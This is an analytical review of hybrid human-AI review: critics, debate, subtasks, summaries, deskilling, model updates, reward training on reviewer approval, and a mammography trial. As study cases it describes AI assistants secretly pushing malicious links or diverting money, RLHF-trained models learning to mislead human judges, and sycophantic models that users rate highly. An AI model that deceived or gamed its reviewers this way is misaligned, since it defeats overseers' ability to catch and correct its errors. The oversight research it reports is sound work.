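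Other ways of expressing doubt may work better. Jain and colleagues mention evidence that people respond more sensibly to uncertainty put into words, and that asking them how confident they are in their own judgement can help. Neither approach can make up for a machine whose confidence doesn't indicate when it is wrong. On the deception tasks, for example, showing GPT-5-mini's confidence in any form would not have helped reviewers decide which verdicts to doubt.

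### Which form suits which cases

How much a verdict helps depends on how often the machine is right. The next table shows an individual rater's overall accuracy at different levels of machine accuracy, assuming raters remain as accurate on each kind of sentence as they were in Jain and colleagues' experiment.

| Machine alone | Person with search results and quotations | Person who also sees reasoning and verdicts |
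|---|---|---|
| 60% | 73.2% | 69.6% |
| 75% | 75.5% | 75.8% |
| 90% | 77.8% | 81.9% |

When the machine is right on 60% of cases, people do best without seeing its verdict. At 90%, the verdict makes them more accurate, but still less accurate than the machine alone. Showing everything is the best of the three options only when the machine is right on roughly 74% to 76% of cases. The real range will vary by task because people's accuracy on each kind of case will vary too, but the calculation shows why it is likely to be narrow. A verdict would help people most on cases that a router would normally leave to the machine.

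A law or company policy may still require a person to decide every case. Showing that person the machine's reasoning and verdicts could then be the better choice if the machine is highly accurate and all errors are equally harmful. But the person would correct only about 45% of the machine's errors, compared with 64% if they saw just the search results and quotations. An organisation may prefer this second option if the machine's errors are more harmful than those people introduce, even though people would then change more of the machine's right answers to wrong ones.

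Quotations work well for questions that can be answered from outside sources. They are harder to use when a reviewer has to judge whether an AI agent behaved suspiciously, because the evidence is spread through the agent's own record. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* proposes showing the whole conversation with suspicious passages highlighted. None of these studies tested this approach, and a reviewer might read only the highlighted passages and miss whatever the machine missed.

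Several possible answers are worth showing when people would struggle to find an answer but can easily check one, as with a question about a long document. The list must also contain the right answer reasonably often when the machine's first choice is wrong, which a designer can measure on old cases before recruiting reviewers. Reviewers may still overlook the right answer, as Shi and colleagues' raters did, so the designer then has to run a trial with them.

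Asking people for their answer before showing them the machine's suits work where people are reasonably accurate on their own and the organisation wants an independent check on the machine. It takes more time, because people have to judge each case fully and then consider the machine's answer. If the organisation plans to use only the initial answer, it can save time by not showing people the machine's answer.

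## Reducing what the human must read: critics, debate and subtasks

Quotations and alternative answers can help a person judge an item, but they also add to the reading. A reviewer who lacks time to read everything needs the machine to reduce that load. The machine can point out faults, argue over the disputed part of a question, answer the easy parts or condense a long record. In each case, it selects what gets human attention, and that selection can also be wrong.

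The effect on accuracy depends on two shares:

faults caught = share of faults that reach the reviewer × share of those that the reviewer recognises

Having less to read may raise the second share, because people who are less rushed can look more closely. But they can't recognise a fault in material they never see.

| Method | What goes in | What the human sees | What is left out | Machine error that can pass unseen |
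|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic | A finished answer, program or paper | Comments on suspected faults | Passages without comments | A fault the critic overlooked |
| Debate | A question and two opposing answers | Arguments for each side | Evidence neither side mentions | A false claim both sides accept |
| Subtasks | A question the machine has split up | Smaller questions, some already answered | Anything no subtask asks about | A bad split, or a confident wrong answer to one part |
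| Summary | A long record | A short version | Details the machine treated as unimportant | A missing detail that would have changed the verdict |
| Filter | Many items or passages | The selected ones | All the others | A faulty item the filter did not select |

A reviewer can often go back to the full material, but always doing so uses up the time the method was meant to save.

### Critics

An AI critic reads an output and comments on what seems wrong with it. Checking a comment is usually quicker than searching for a fault. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI tested this approach on computer code with a model called CriticGPT. According to Shi and colleagues' review, people performed better with CriticGPT than without it, but no better than the model alone. However, a person working with CriticGPT reported fewer invented bugs than the model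 did by itself.

Newer AI critics find many flaws that people miss. *PRISM* (2026) compared AI systems with human peer reviewers of research papers. The most thorough system found 64.4% of the critical flaws and 47.0% of the minor ones, while the human reviewers found 31.1% and 25.3%. An editor who read only that system's comments would still miss at least 35.6% of the critical flaws.

The systems in *PRISM* invented only minor flaws, so an editor short of time could start with the comments marked critical. This may not hold in other fields. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested language models as reviewers of code for computer chip designs. The models rarely missed bugs but often rejected correct designs.

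Suppose an engineer has 100 designs to check, 10 of them faulty, and a critic flags all 10 along with 30 sound ones. Examining only the flagged designs cuts the engineer's reading by 60% and misses no faults. But three-quarters of the flags are false alarms, which can cause alert fatigue.

In *RTLReviewBench*, asking the models to give their reasoning before their verdict improved their performance more than any other change. The benchmark also showed that testing on artificially planted bugs can make a critic look better than it is, because those tests hid how often the models missed real bugs. To learn what its critic misses, an organisation should therefore test it on real past defects where possible.

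These results describe critics working alone. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study of people using them, in which expert developers received AI-written code reviews. The developers found more low-severity problems but no more high-severity ones, and they saved no time. The AI reviews had redirected their attention, possibly to minor comments they would otherwise have ignored.

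People also have difficulty noticing when a machine reviewer is wrong. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors among the judgements of three AI agents that assessed teaching videos, and experts then checked those judgements. The experts caught 51% of the false positives and 40% of the false negatives, and they objected to 10% of the correct judgements. They did much better than guessing but missed more than half of the planted errors.

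### Debate

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides who is right. If one step in a twenty-step argument is false, a judge with little time might miss it. The opponent has a reason to find that step and point it out, so the judge can concentrate on the disputed step instead of checking all twenty. Engels similarly argues that a weak judge may be unable to verify a persuasive system's claims but may notice a contradiction once an opponent exposes it.

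Debate works only if the opponent finds the false step and the judge can tell who is right about it. Two copies of the same model may both believe a false premise, and so neither will challenge it. The simple form of debate that Engels studied also assumes that both sides try to win. In those games, more capable AI judges did better, while more capable deceivers gained no advantage. That is encouraging for oversight, but a human judge can't be replaced with a more capable version.

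#### When debate has helped human judges

Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that single-turn debates did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. But Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) found that people judged more accurately after a debate than after consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. Shi and colleagues conclude from this research that debate helps mainly when the debaters know something the judge doesn't, for example because only they have read the text.

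How well debate appears to work depends heavily on what it is compared with. According to *Confirmation bias*, the consultants in the 2023 and 2024 studies argued for the right answer only half the time, so a judge who always believed them would be right on 50% of the questions. An open consultant argues for whichever answer it thinks is right. If it is right on 90% of the questions, a judge who always believes it will be too. A debate that brings judges to 80% would easily beat the first kind of consultant but clearly lose to the second.

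*Confirmation bias* compared its forms of assistance with open consultancy, the harder baseline, and found that they gave human judges no overall advantage. It also reported no known published test, as of 2025, in which any such method had beaten a modern frontier model acting as an open consultant to human judges. Its methods were simple and its questions had only two possible answers, so more elaborate debates might do better.

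The fair comparison for debate depends on how far the organisation trusts the machine. If the machine is usually right and has no reason to mislead, the realistic alternative is open consultancy, and debate may only add reading. If the machine might deliberately argue for a false answer, its accuracy on ordinary questions is weak evidence of how reliable it will be in those cases, and a consultant who is wrong half the time is a better model of the risk.

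#### Recent studies with human judges

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on factual claims about COVID-19, a subject on which many judges already held strong views. With debate, human judges were right 70.1% of the time. Language models instructed to judge as people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time. So even when debate helps people, they may not be the most accurate judges of it, and the case for using them depends on them making different errors from the machines.

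*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) recorded what judges believed before each debate, so that people who already knew the answer would not make the debate look effective. Human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Judgements people made with high confidence after the debate were also more reliable, and this could help an organisation decide which judgements to check again.

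Comparing beliefs before and after a debate doesn't show whether the opposition between the two sides caused the change, since a single honest explanation might have helped as much. The paper also claims that the benefit carried over to related subtopics, where accuracy went from 50.6% to 58.4%, but with a p-value of 1.0 this result doesn't statistically support the claim.

Debate saves time only if the judge would otherwise have to read more than the two sides write. For a short item such as a single sentence, debate is more likely to add reading, as the opposing write-ups did in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study. It is best suited to long documents or records in which the whole dispute depends on a few passages.

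### Subtasks

Instead of arguing about a whole question, the machine can break it up and give people only the parts it is unsure about. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* tested a procedure with four steps:

1. GPT-5-mini splits the question into smaller ones.
2. It answers each of these and states its confidence from 0 to 1.
3. A person answers the ones where its confidence is below 0.8, and may also change the others.
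4. GPT-5-mini combines all the answers into a final one.

On average, the model split a question into about nine subtasks and sent 20% of them to people. If its confidence reliably indicates which subtasks need a person, people work on an average of fewer than two small questions instead of one large one.

The researchers tried this on the 122 test questions where GPT-5-mini had low confidence in its overall answer. The table gives the number of right answers, calculated from the published percentages. The human figures are majority answers.

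| Type of question (number) | Unaided people | GPT-5-mini alone | With subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual search (20) | 9 | 6 | 11 |
| Long stories, from QuALITY (16) | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Very hard expert questions (11) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Graduate-level science, from GPQA Diamond (12) | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Reasoning puzzles (46) | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| Deceptive behaviour by AI assistants (17) | 9 | 14 | 0 |
| All (122) | 43 | 46 | 36 |

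The groups are small, so a difference of two or three answers means little. Overall, the procedure produced fewer right answers than either unaided people or the model alone.

The factual questions are the most promising case. Many required several facts, such as the year of one event and the name of somebody who took office that year. A person could look up each fact as a separate subtask, and the model sent 48.6% of these subtasks to people.

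The gain on the long stories looks larger, but we can learn less from it about people. The model sent people only 0.5% of the subtasks, answered the rest itself and then combined the answers. The result was exactly as accurate as the model alone. The researchers suggest that the subtasks helped people focus on the relevant passages, but the number of right answers may have risen from 6 to 10 simply because the model replaced the human.

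#### When the split loses the question

In the 17 deception cases, people had to decide whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. In one, an AI tutor secretly tried to make a user click on a malicious link while they discussed gardening. GPT-5-mini split this case into ten subtasks on topics such as weeds and keeping cats away. In another, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account. GPT-5-mini split that case into 14 subtasks about spreadsheet columns and checking payments, answered them all with high confidence, and sent none to a person. No subtask in either case was about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

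The paper's introduction describes the result on deception as a change of 0 percentage points, but its detailed results show that accuracy fell to 0%. Even guessing should get some yes-or-no questions right, so many of the final answers probably didn't address the question. GPT-5-mini had judged 14 of the 17 cases correctly when it considered them whole, and unaided people had judged 9 correctly, so the failure came from splitting the question.

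Splitting the work into subtasks failed on the science questions for a different reason. Most of them required combining several expert constraints at once, for example to work out the structure of a molecule. On some, GPT-5-mini gave every subtask a confidence of at least 0.9, sent none to a person and still reached a wrong final answer. Subtasks therefore have the same gap as routing by confidence, because a person doesn't see the errors the model is confident about. On some logic puzzles, the model translated each statement into formal logic but created no subtask for the hard step of solving the puzzle.

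#### Did people see the machine's answers?

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* is inconsistent about whether participants saw the AI's answers. According to its method section and its description of the screen, each subtask appeared with the AI's answer and a marker of its confidence. In the results section and the analysis of over-reliance, however, participants answered without seeing the AI's answers. They probably did see them, because the description of the screen is more detailed and participants could hardly have changed the AI's confident answers without seeing them.

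The inconsistency matters because the researchers say subtasks caused less over-reliance than showing two complete answers because people didn't see the model's answers. If people did see them, that explanation fails. The procedure also had little benefit. Compared with unaided individuals, accuracy fell 7.7 points on questions the model got right and rose 1.2 points on those it got wrong, and both changes could be due to chance.

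#### Keeping the objective in view

Shi and colleagues changed the procedure so that the original question would not be lost. Gemini stated the overall objective, explained why each subtask was relevant and could split unresolved parts again. It answered each subtask several times and used the agreement between the answers as its measure of confidence. The rater then reviewed the final response.

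Unlike in the earlier study, accuracy did not collapse on deception tasks. On test transcripts of AI agents that may have committed sabotage, human committees were right about 61% of the time without assistance and 71.7% with it, which matched Gemini's accuracy alone. On the other set of deceptive messages, accuracy hardly changed, rising from 46.9% to 48.0%. The model, raters and cases all differed from the earlier study, so the improved instructions may not be the only reason for the better result.

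On the cultural-knowledge questions, Gemini had already answered 96% of the subtasks when raters received them, and in 86.5% of sessions it had answered all of them. Raters were therefore mostly approving Gemini's work, with the same risk of over-reliance as when they see a complete answer.

A set of small questions can also steer a person more subtly than a verdict can. In one case, raters had to choose between two chatbot replies. Without assistance, all three chose the reply that the original user had preferred, in 27 to 80 seconds. With assistance, they saw a series of comparisons that Gemini had already answered in favour of the other reply, and all three chose that reply, in 57 to 347 seconds. The raters probably felt that they were using the extra time to check carefully, but every comparison repeated Gemini's preference.

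In another case, Gemini answered correctly, but its subtasks led raters to wrong answers. The question asked for a Danish film director born a certain number of years after two other people. Three raters each received a different chain of smaller questions, starting from a different suggested fact, and each named a different wrong director. One of the three unaided raters found the right one. Shi and colleagues chose these examples because assistance had a large effect on them, so the examples show how the method can fail but not how often.

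### Summaries, filters and omission error

A summary saves the most reading because the reviewer may never open the original. Its characteristic fault is omission error, in which the machine leaves out something the reviewer needed. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) point out in *COVERAGE-TRACE* that an omission leaves nothing in the summary to inspect. A summary can lack a condition or quantity that would change the decision even if every sentence in it is accurate and well supported.

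In Hossain and colleagues' auditor example, a summary of the log could accurately describe the agent creating a file and asking to send it to an approved recipient. If the summary didn't mention the raw invoice rows, a reader would have no reason to object.

A filter creates the same problem on a larger scale. If it selects 20 of 1,000 items for a person to review, the organisation cannot infer anything about faults in the other 980 from that person's error rate on the 20.

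*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a paper on AI-written clinical notes, cites a study in which reviewing physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the omissions that researchers had planted, and about the same share of other planted errors. In a different study, clinicians who had the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions. Comparing a summary with its source also takes much of the time that the summary was supposed to save.

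AI judges don't clearly solve the problem. The best arrangements in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* caught between 24.6% and 36.9% of omissions. This is close to the physicians' rate, but the tasks and documents differed, so the comparison is rough.

A more promising approach is to search the source for important material that the summary lacks. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, trained a system on summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were widely used. The system learned which sentences in a patient's record clinicians tend to include, and it shows the reader any that an AI-written summary doesn't cover. Checking one summary took just under 20 seconds at most, at a cost of between 3 and 13 US cents.

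The reader then has a short list of possible omissions to check instead of the full record. But the system learned from what clinicians usually included, so it may miss a detail that rarely matters but is decisive for this patient. For the same reason, a detector trained on ordinary agent logs might miss a new form of misconduct.

Karkehabadi and colleagues test for omissions one fact at a time. They change a single fact in the source, keep the summary the same, and measure how much this lowers the probability that a language model assigns to the summary. The probability should drop sharply if the summary includes the fact and change little if it omits it. This could verify that a summary covers a list of facts, but someone has to choose those facts beforehand.

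### Time saved and accuracy gained

Few of these studies measured both time and accuracy, and the results of those that did are not encouraging. The expert developers saved no time with AI reviews, and in Shi and colleagues' study, large increases in completion time did not consistently come with better judgements. But most of the experiments gave people enough time to judge every item, so they provide little evidence about cases where people can't get through all the material and the rest goes unchecked, which is when an organisation most needs to cut reading.

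Suppose 10 of 30 agent logs contain a fault. A full log takes 10 minutes to read, and a tired reviewer recognises 60% of the faults in the logs they read. Summaries take 2 minutes each and include only half of the faults, but the reviewer recognises 80% of those included.

| Reviewer's time | Full logs only | Summaries only | Summaries, then full logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.2 faults | 4 faults | 4 faults |
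| 5 hours | 6 faults | 4 faults | 7.3 faults |

With one hour, the reviewer can read only 6 full logs, which contain 2 faults on average. Reading all 30 summaries catches more than three times as many faults, even though half of the faults don't show up in them. With five hours, the reviewer can read every log in full, and relying on the summaries would miss faults that the reviewer could have found.

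The last column shows how machine summaries could reduce the reviewer's overload and leave time to catch some of the faults the summaries miss. The reviewer reads all the summaries in the first hour, then spends the other four hours on the full logs of cases that looked sound. That is enough time to read 24 of the remaining 26 logs and catch about 3.3 of the 6 faults still in them. The calculation leaves out the time that false alarms would take. It also assumes that the reviewer reads a full log just as attentively after a reassuring summary, which the evidence on automation bias gives good reason to doubt. A second reviewer who hasn't seen the summaries could read those logs instead.

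The result also depends on what share of the faults the summaries include. In this example, a reviewer with one hour does better with summaries than with full logs if the summaries include more than 15% of the faults. For a reviewer with five hours who uses only one or the other, the threshold is 75%. An organisation can estimate the share its summaries include by summarising old logs with known faults, but the estimate may be too high if the system under review has learned to make its misconduct look routine.

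## How the combination changes with practice, model updates and training

A test on old cases predicts how a hybrid arrangement will perform only if the people, the machine reviewer and the overseen system stay much the same. All three tend to change. People gain or lose skill, a newer model replaces the machine reviewer, and developers may train the overseen system on the reviewers' verdicts.

### Reviewers who improve with practice

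Jain and colleagues ran a third wave of their fact-checking experiment with the same pool of raters, many of whom had by then practised on this task or similar ones. Over all 1,918 sentences, the average unaided rater was right 82.7% of the time, up from 75.1% in the first wave. On the 280 sentences where the machine had low confidence, unaided accuracy was 74.1%, up from 67.3% in the second wave. The pool's membership may have changed between waves, so weaker raters dropping out could account for part of the rise.

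Search results and quotations raised raters' accuracy on the 280 sentences by 6 points in the second wave but made no significant difference in the third. In the third wave, raters who saw the machine's full output, including its reasoning, verdicts and confidence, were right 70.0% of the time, significantly less often than unaided raters. The same output had not significantly reduced overall accuracy in the second wave.

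A likely reason is that practised raters can find the relevant passages themselves. They also stand to lose more accuracy by following a machine that is right on only 60.5% of these sentences. An organisation that chooses its form of assistance by testing newcomers could therefore make its experienced staff less accurate.

Practice made routing more useful, however. When a majority of practised, unaided raters decided the low-confidence sentences, overall accuracy was 90.3%, 2.6 points above the machine alone. The gain in the first wave was 1.6 points. One practised rater per sentence gave 89.7%, slightly better than the 89.3% from majorities of newcomers.

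### Reviewers who lose skill

People who work with a machine every day may get less practice at judging cases alone. If their unaided performance gets worse as a result, researchers call it deskilling.

Much of the recent debate concerns colonoscopy, in which an endoscopist inspects the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported on 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system for spotting growths. They compared colonoscopies done without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that the endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the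 association remained after adjustment for other factors.

Doctors apparently didn't choose which patients to examine with the AI, since Zhou (2025) reports in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that its use depended on the date of the examination. But the study has other weaknesses. In comments published by Science Media Centre Spain, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London points out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that the patient groups before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and that the study didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. The number of adenomas per colonoscopy and the detection of advanced growths also didn't fall significantly, which is hard to explain if the doctors had lost skill.

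According to a press release on Scimex, a science news site, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of procedures with the AI switched on, a lower rate than they had achieved alone before its introduction. Either the AI made up for only part of a large loss of skill, or something else, such as the workload or the mix of patients, lowered detection both with and without it.

A prospective trial in Norway found no lasting loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

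| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while it was on, but neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp in the last phase were 0.93 times their odds in the first (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish study's figure for adenomas was 0.69, so the trial's result makes a lasting drop of that size unlikely but doesn't rule out a smaller one. The inexperienced doctors' results are harder to interpret because they had well over a year of additional practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden a loss, and three of them performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

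The two studies also measured skill at different times. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they worked without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may therefore disappear once doctors stop using AI. The Polish design is closer to a hybrid arrangement in which reviewers get machine help on only some cases.

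Other studies are mildly reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues describe three years of observations by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline and the doctors who found the most adenomas kept improving. An editorial on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, treats the results as encouraging, but ordinary learning over three years could again have hidden a loss of skill.

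Aviation may be a better guide to review work. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports that automation leaves pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakens their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. A person supervising an AI agent needs the same abilities.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". As agents do more, their users have fewer occasions to look for evidence or work through a problem, and they lose track of what the agent is doing. This leaves them poorly prepared for the rare failure in which they must intervene, as Bainbridge warned in 1983. Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise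 actions in the middle of a long plan.

This position paper collects evidence for its argument but doesn't test that argument. Some of the evidence comes from people who used AI to write essays or do their own work, not from people reviewing a machine's work. Jain and colleagues' raters became more accurate with practice at a reviewing task, so oversight doesn't always make the overseer worse. The danger is probably greatest where reviewers have come to do little more than approve what the machine proposes.

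Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the underlying task without AI and rotate between assisted and unassisted work. They also suggest watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026), which models how much human skill a firm should keep in reserve, mentions requiring staff to handle a minimum number of cases alone before they get access to AI. Such practice reduces output now, and the skill it preserves is needed less often as the AI improves. But a firm that neglects it may also lose staff, because people who can change jobs have reason to leave a firm where they learn little.

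### When the machine reviewer is updated

People who work with the same machine for a while can learn where it tends to fail. Suppose a machine judges 100 sentences and makes 20 errors, all about dates. A reviewer who has noticed this pattern checks every date, corrects 18 of the errors and accepts everything else, so 98 of the final answers are right.

An updated machine gets 90 of the 100 right, but its 10 errors now involve quotations. If the reviewer still checks only the dates, she corrects none of them. Their combined accuracy falls from 98% to 90%, even though the machine's own accuracy has risen by 10 points.

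In 2019, Gagan Bansal and colleagues described this problem in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*. Their experiments with people showed that an update could make the AI more accurate and the team less so. They proposed measuring an update's compatibility:

compatibility = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version got right

In the example, the old version got 80 sentences right and the new one gets 70 of those right, so compatibility is 87.5%. A different update could also reach 90% accuracy by correcting 10 of the date errors and adding no new ones. Its compatibility would be 100%, and a reviewer who still caught nine in ten date errors would bring the final accuracy to 99%. Bansal and colleagues suggested training new versions with an extra penalty for errors on cases the old version got right, though this may make the machine slightly less accurate.

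The participants worked on a simple task in which the AI's errors followed a pattern they could learn. Reviewers may never learn such a pattern for a language model, in which case an update would disrupt their reviewing less. But reviewers who have learned a pattern may not notice when an update changes it, just as few participants in the heart-sound trial noticed the AI's decline.

An update can also disrupt routing, even if people never see the machine's answers. A cut-off of 62% fits one model's confidence figures. A new model may give low confidence to different sentences, including some on which it is more accurate than people. Running both versions on the same marked cases shows which cases the new one gets wrong that the old one got right, and whether the cut-off still makes sense. The organisation has to test assisted people again to find out whether they catch the new errors.

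### Training on the reviewers' approval

Developers often train a language model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate the model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and training adjusts the first model to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. A developer could use the joint verdicts of human and machine reviewers in the same way. An answer with faults that both reviewers miss would then earn the same reward as a correct answer.

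Suppose 70% of a system's outputs are right, 25% have a fault that at least one reviewer usually catches, and 5% have a fault that both always miss. An output earns a reward only if both reviewers approve it. They approve 90% of the right outputs, because they raise some false alarms, 20% of the outputs with catchable faults, and all of those with faults they both miss. In a simple model of training, each kind of output becomes more or less common according to how often the reviewers approve it:

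new share = old share × approval rate ÷ average approval rate

The average approval rate at the start is 73% (0.70 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 1). After one round, the share of correct outputs rises from 70% to 86% (0.70 × 0.90 ÷ 0.73), and the share with jointly missed faults rises from 5% to 7% (0.05 ÷ 0.73).

| Rounds of training | Right | Catchable faults | Faults both miss | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
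| 0 | 70% | 25% | 5% | 73% |
| 1 | 86% | 7% | 7% | 86% |
| 3 | 91% | Under 1% | 9% | 91% |
| 10 | 83% | 0% | 17% | 92% |

For the first three rounds, training removes the faults that reviewers can catch, roughly as the developer wants. After that, almost all the remaining faults are ones that neither reviewer sees. The reviewers approve all of these but only 90% of correct outputs, so training gradually replaces correct outputs with faulty ones. Between rounds 3 and 10, accuracy falls by 8 points while approval rises slightly. A developer who watched only the approval rate would think the system was still improving.

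Real training is less regular. The system might learn to phrase right answers in ways that avoid false alarms, which would slow the growth of missed faults. It might also develop new faults that the reviewers don't notice, which would speed that growth.

#### Models that learned to convince people

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes wrong answers more convincing. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer. Another model wrote programs, and 10 students had up to ten minutes to test each program and decide whether it worked.

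For the questions, the researchers tried one reward that imitated people's judgements of similar answers and arguments, and another that imitated the general preferences of chatbot users. For the programs, they rewarded code that passed two very simple tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly relied on simple tests. In all three cases, training raised human approval but barely changed how often the models were right.

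| Reward used in training | Change in human approval | Wrong outputs people accepted, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements of similar answers | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| General chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Simple program tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they weren't trying less hard. The wrong answers had become harder to recognise. The question-answering model's arguments for them were more consistent and used more convincing invented or selected evidence. The programs were harder to read, and some faulty ones passed every test the students wrote.

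Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for correct answers. These models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the harm, rather than reinforcement learning in general. However, the models were small and are now old. The programming reward also checked correctness only with two easy tests, which made a gap between approval and accuracy especially likely in that task.

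Newer studies that Mitchell and colleagues cite show that user approval can still reward the wrong behaviour. In one, AI models sided with users more often than people judging the same situations did, and users preferred and trusted the more agreeable models. Another found that users favourably rated conversations with Claude that left their beliefs or actions less in line with reality. These studies show that training on approval could reinforce the behaviour, but not that it produced it.

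#### Approval from people and machines together

Jain and colleagues think a mixed team may resist this kind of exploitation better than people or machines alone, because an output would have to get past two reviewers with different weaknesses, but they did not test this. Wen and colleagues used rewards that imitated only human judgement, so their results and the overlap between human and machine errors suggest but do not directly show that faults missed by both reviewers would become more common under hybrid approval.

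The simple model of training only partly supports Jain and colleagues' idea. In the earlier example of fixed rules with overlapping errors, letting a machine reject items as well cut missed faults from 30% to 13.3%, so training has fewer to reward at the start. But it also raised false alarms from 5% to 11.9% of sound items, which makes training favour missed faults over correct outputs more strongly. If these rates stayed fixed, missed faults would be more common with the pair than with the human alone after about 11 rounds.

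In practice, the rates may not stay fixed. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop in which tired reviewers approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, training makes such summaries more common, and reviewers then check even less carefully. They propose checking whether an agent's style changes as its users tire, and auditing approvals against independent measures of how well people are reviewing. In the example, the audit would reveal the decline after round 3 only if it included evidence that neither original reviewer had used, such as results from more demanding tests.

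## Two hybrid systems in use: breast screening and pretrial release

Few organisations can check their reviewers' decisions against evidence that no reviewer had. Breast screening programmes can, because some women with a clear mammogram are diagnosed with breast cancer before their next screening. Doctors call these interval cancers, and a rise in them suggests that the people or machines reading the mammograms are missing more cancers. In pretrial release, a judge decides whether an arrested person must deposit money to go free until trial. Courts have a comparable check only for people released without that condition.

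Researchers have run randomised trials of machine assistance in both fields. In breast screening, radiologists with AI support found more cancers while doing much less reading. In court, an algorithm's recommendations did not measurably change how often a judge decided correctly.

### The MASAI trial: one reader or two

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram, but a shortage of specialists makes this hard to sustain in several countries, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*. The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether AI could pick out the examinations that need a second reader. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that the AI system scored each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk, and that one radiologist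 read those scored 1 to 9 while two read those scored 10. The system also highlighted suspicious areas in the images, according to The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*.

The arrangement mixes routing with assistance, but the machine never decides a case alone. Its score determines only how many people look.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to standard double reading without AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results. The detection and workload figures in the table come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. The recall and false-positive figures come from an interim analysis of the first 80,033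 women, summarised in *Augmentation or erosion?*.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Women recalled for more tests (interim) | 2.2% | 2.0% |
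| False positives (interim) | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Reading workload | 44% lower | – |

If workload means the number of readings, a 44% cut leaves about 1.12 readings per examination, so roughly one examination in eight still had two readers. Reading time may have fallen by less, because suspicious images take longer to read.

The trial doesn't establish that AI reduced interval cancers, although AusDoc's headline credits AI with a 12% cut. The rates correspond to about 82 women in the AI group and 93 in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so the researchers narrowly ruled out an increase of 20% or more, as they had set out to do.

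The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant (p = 0.031), but it comes mainly from the additional cancers found at screening. Sensitivity would have risen to about 78% even if the interval cancer rate had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000 women. With AI support, radiologists found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only 0.2 fewer interval cancers, so most of the additional cancers would probably not otherwise have been diagnosed within two years. Some might have been found at a later screening, when they could have been harder to treat. Others might never have caused harm, and doctors call the detection of such cancers overdiagnosis.

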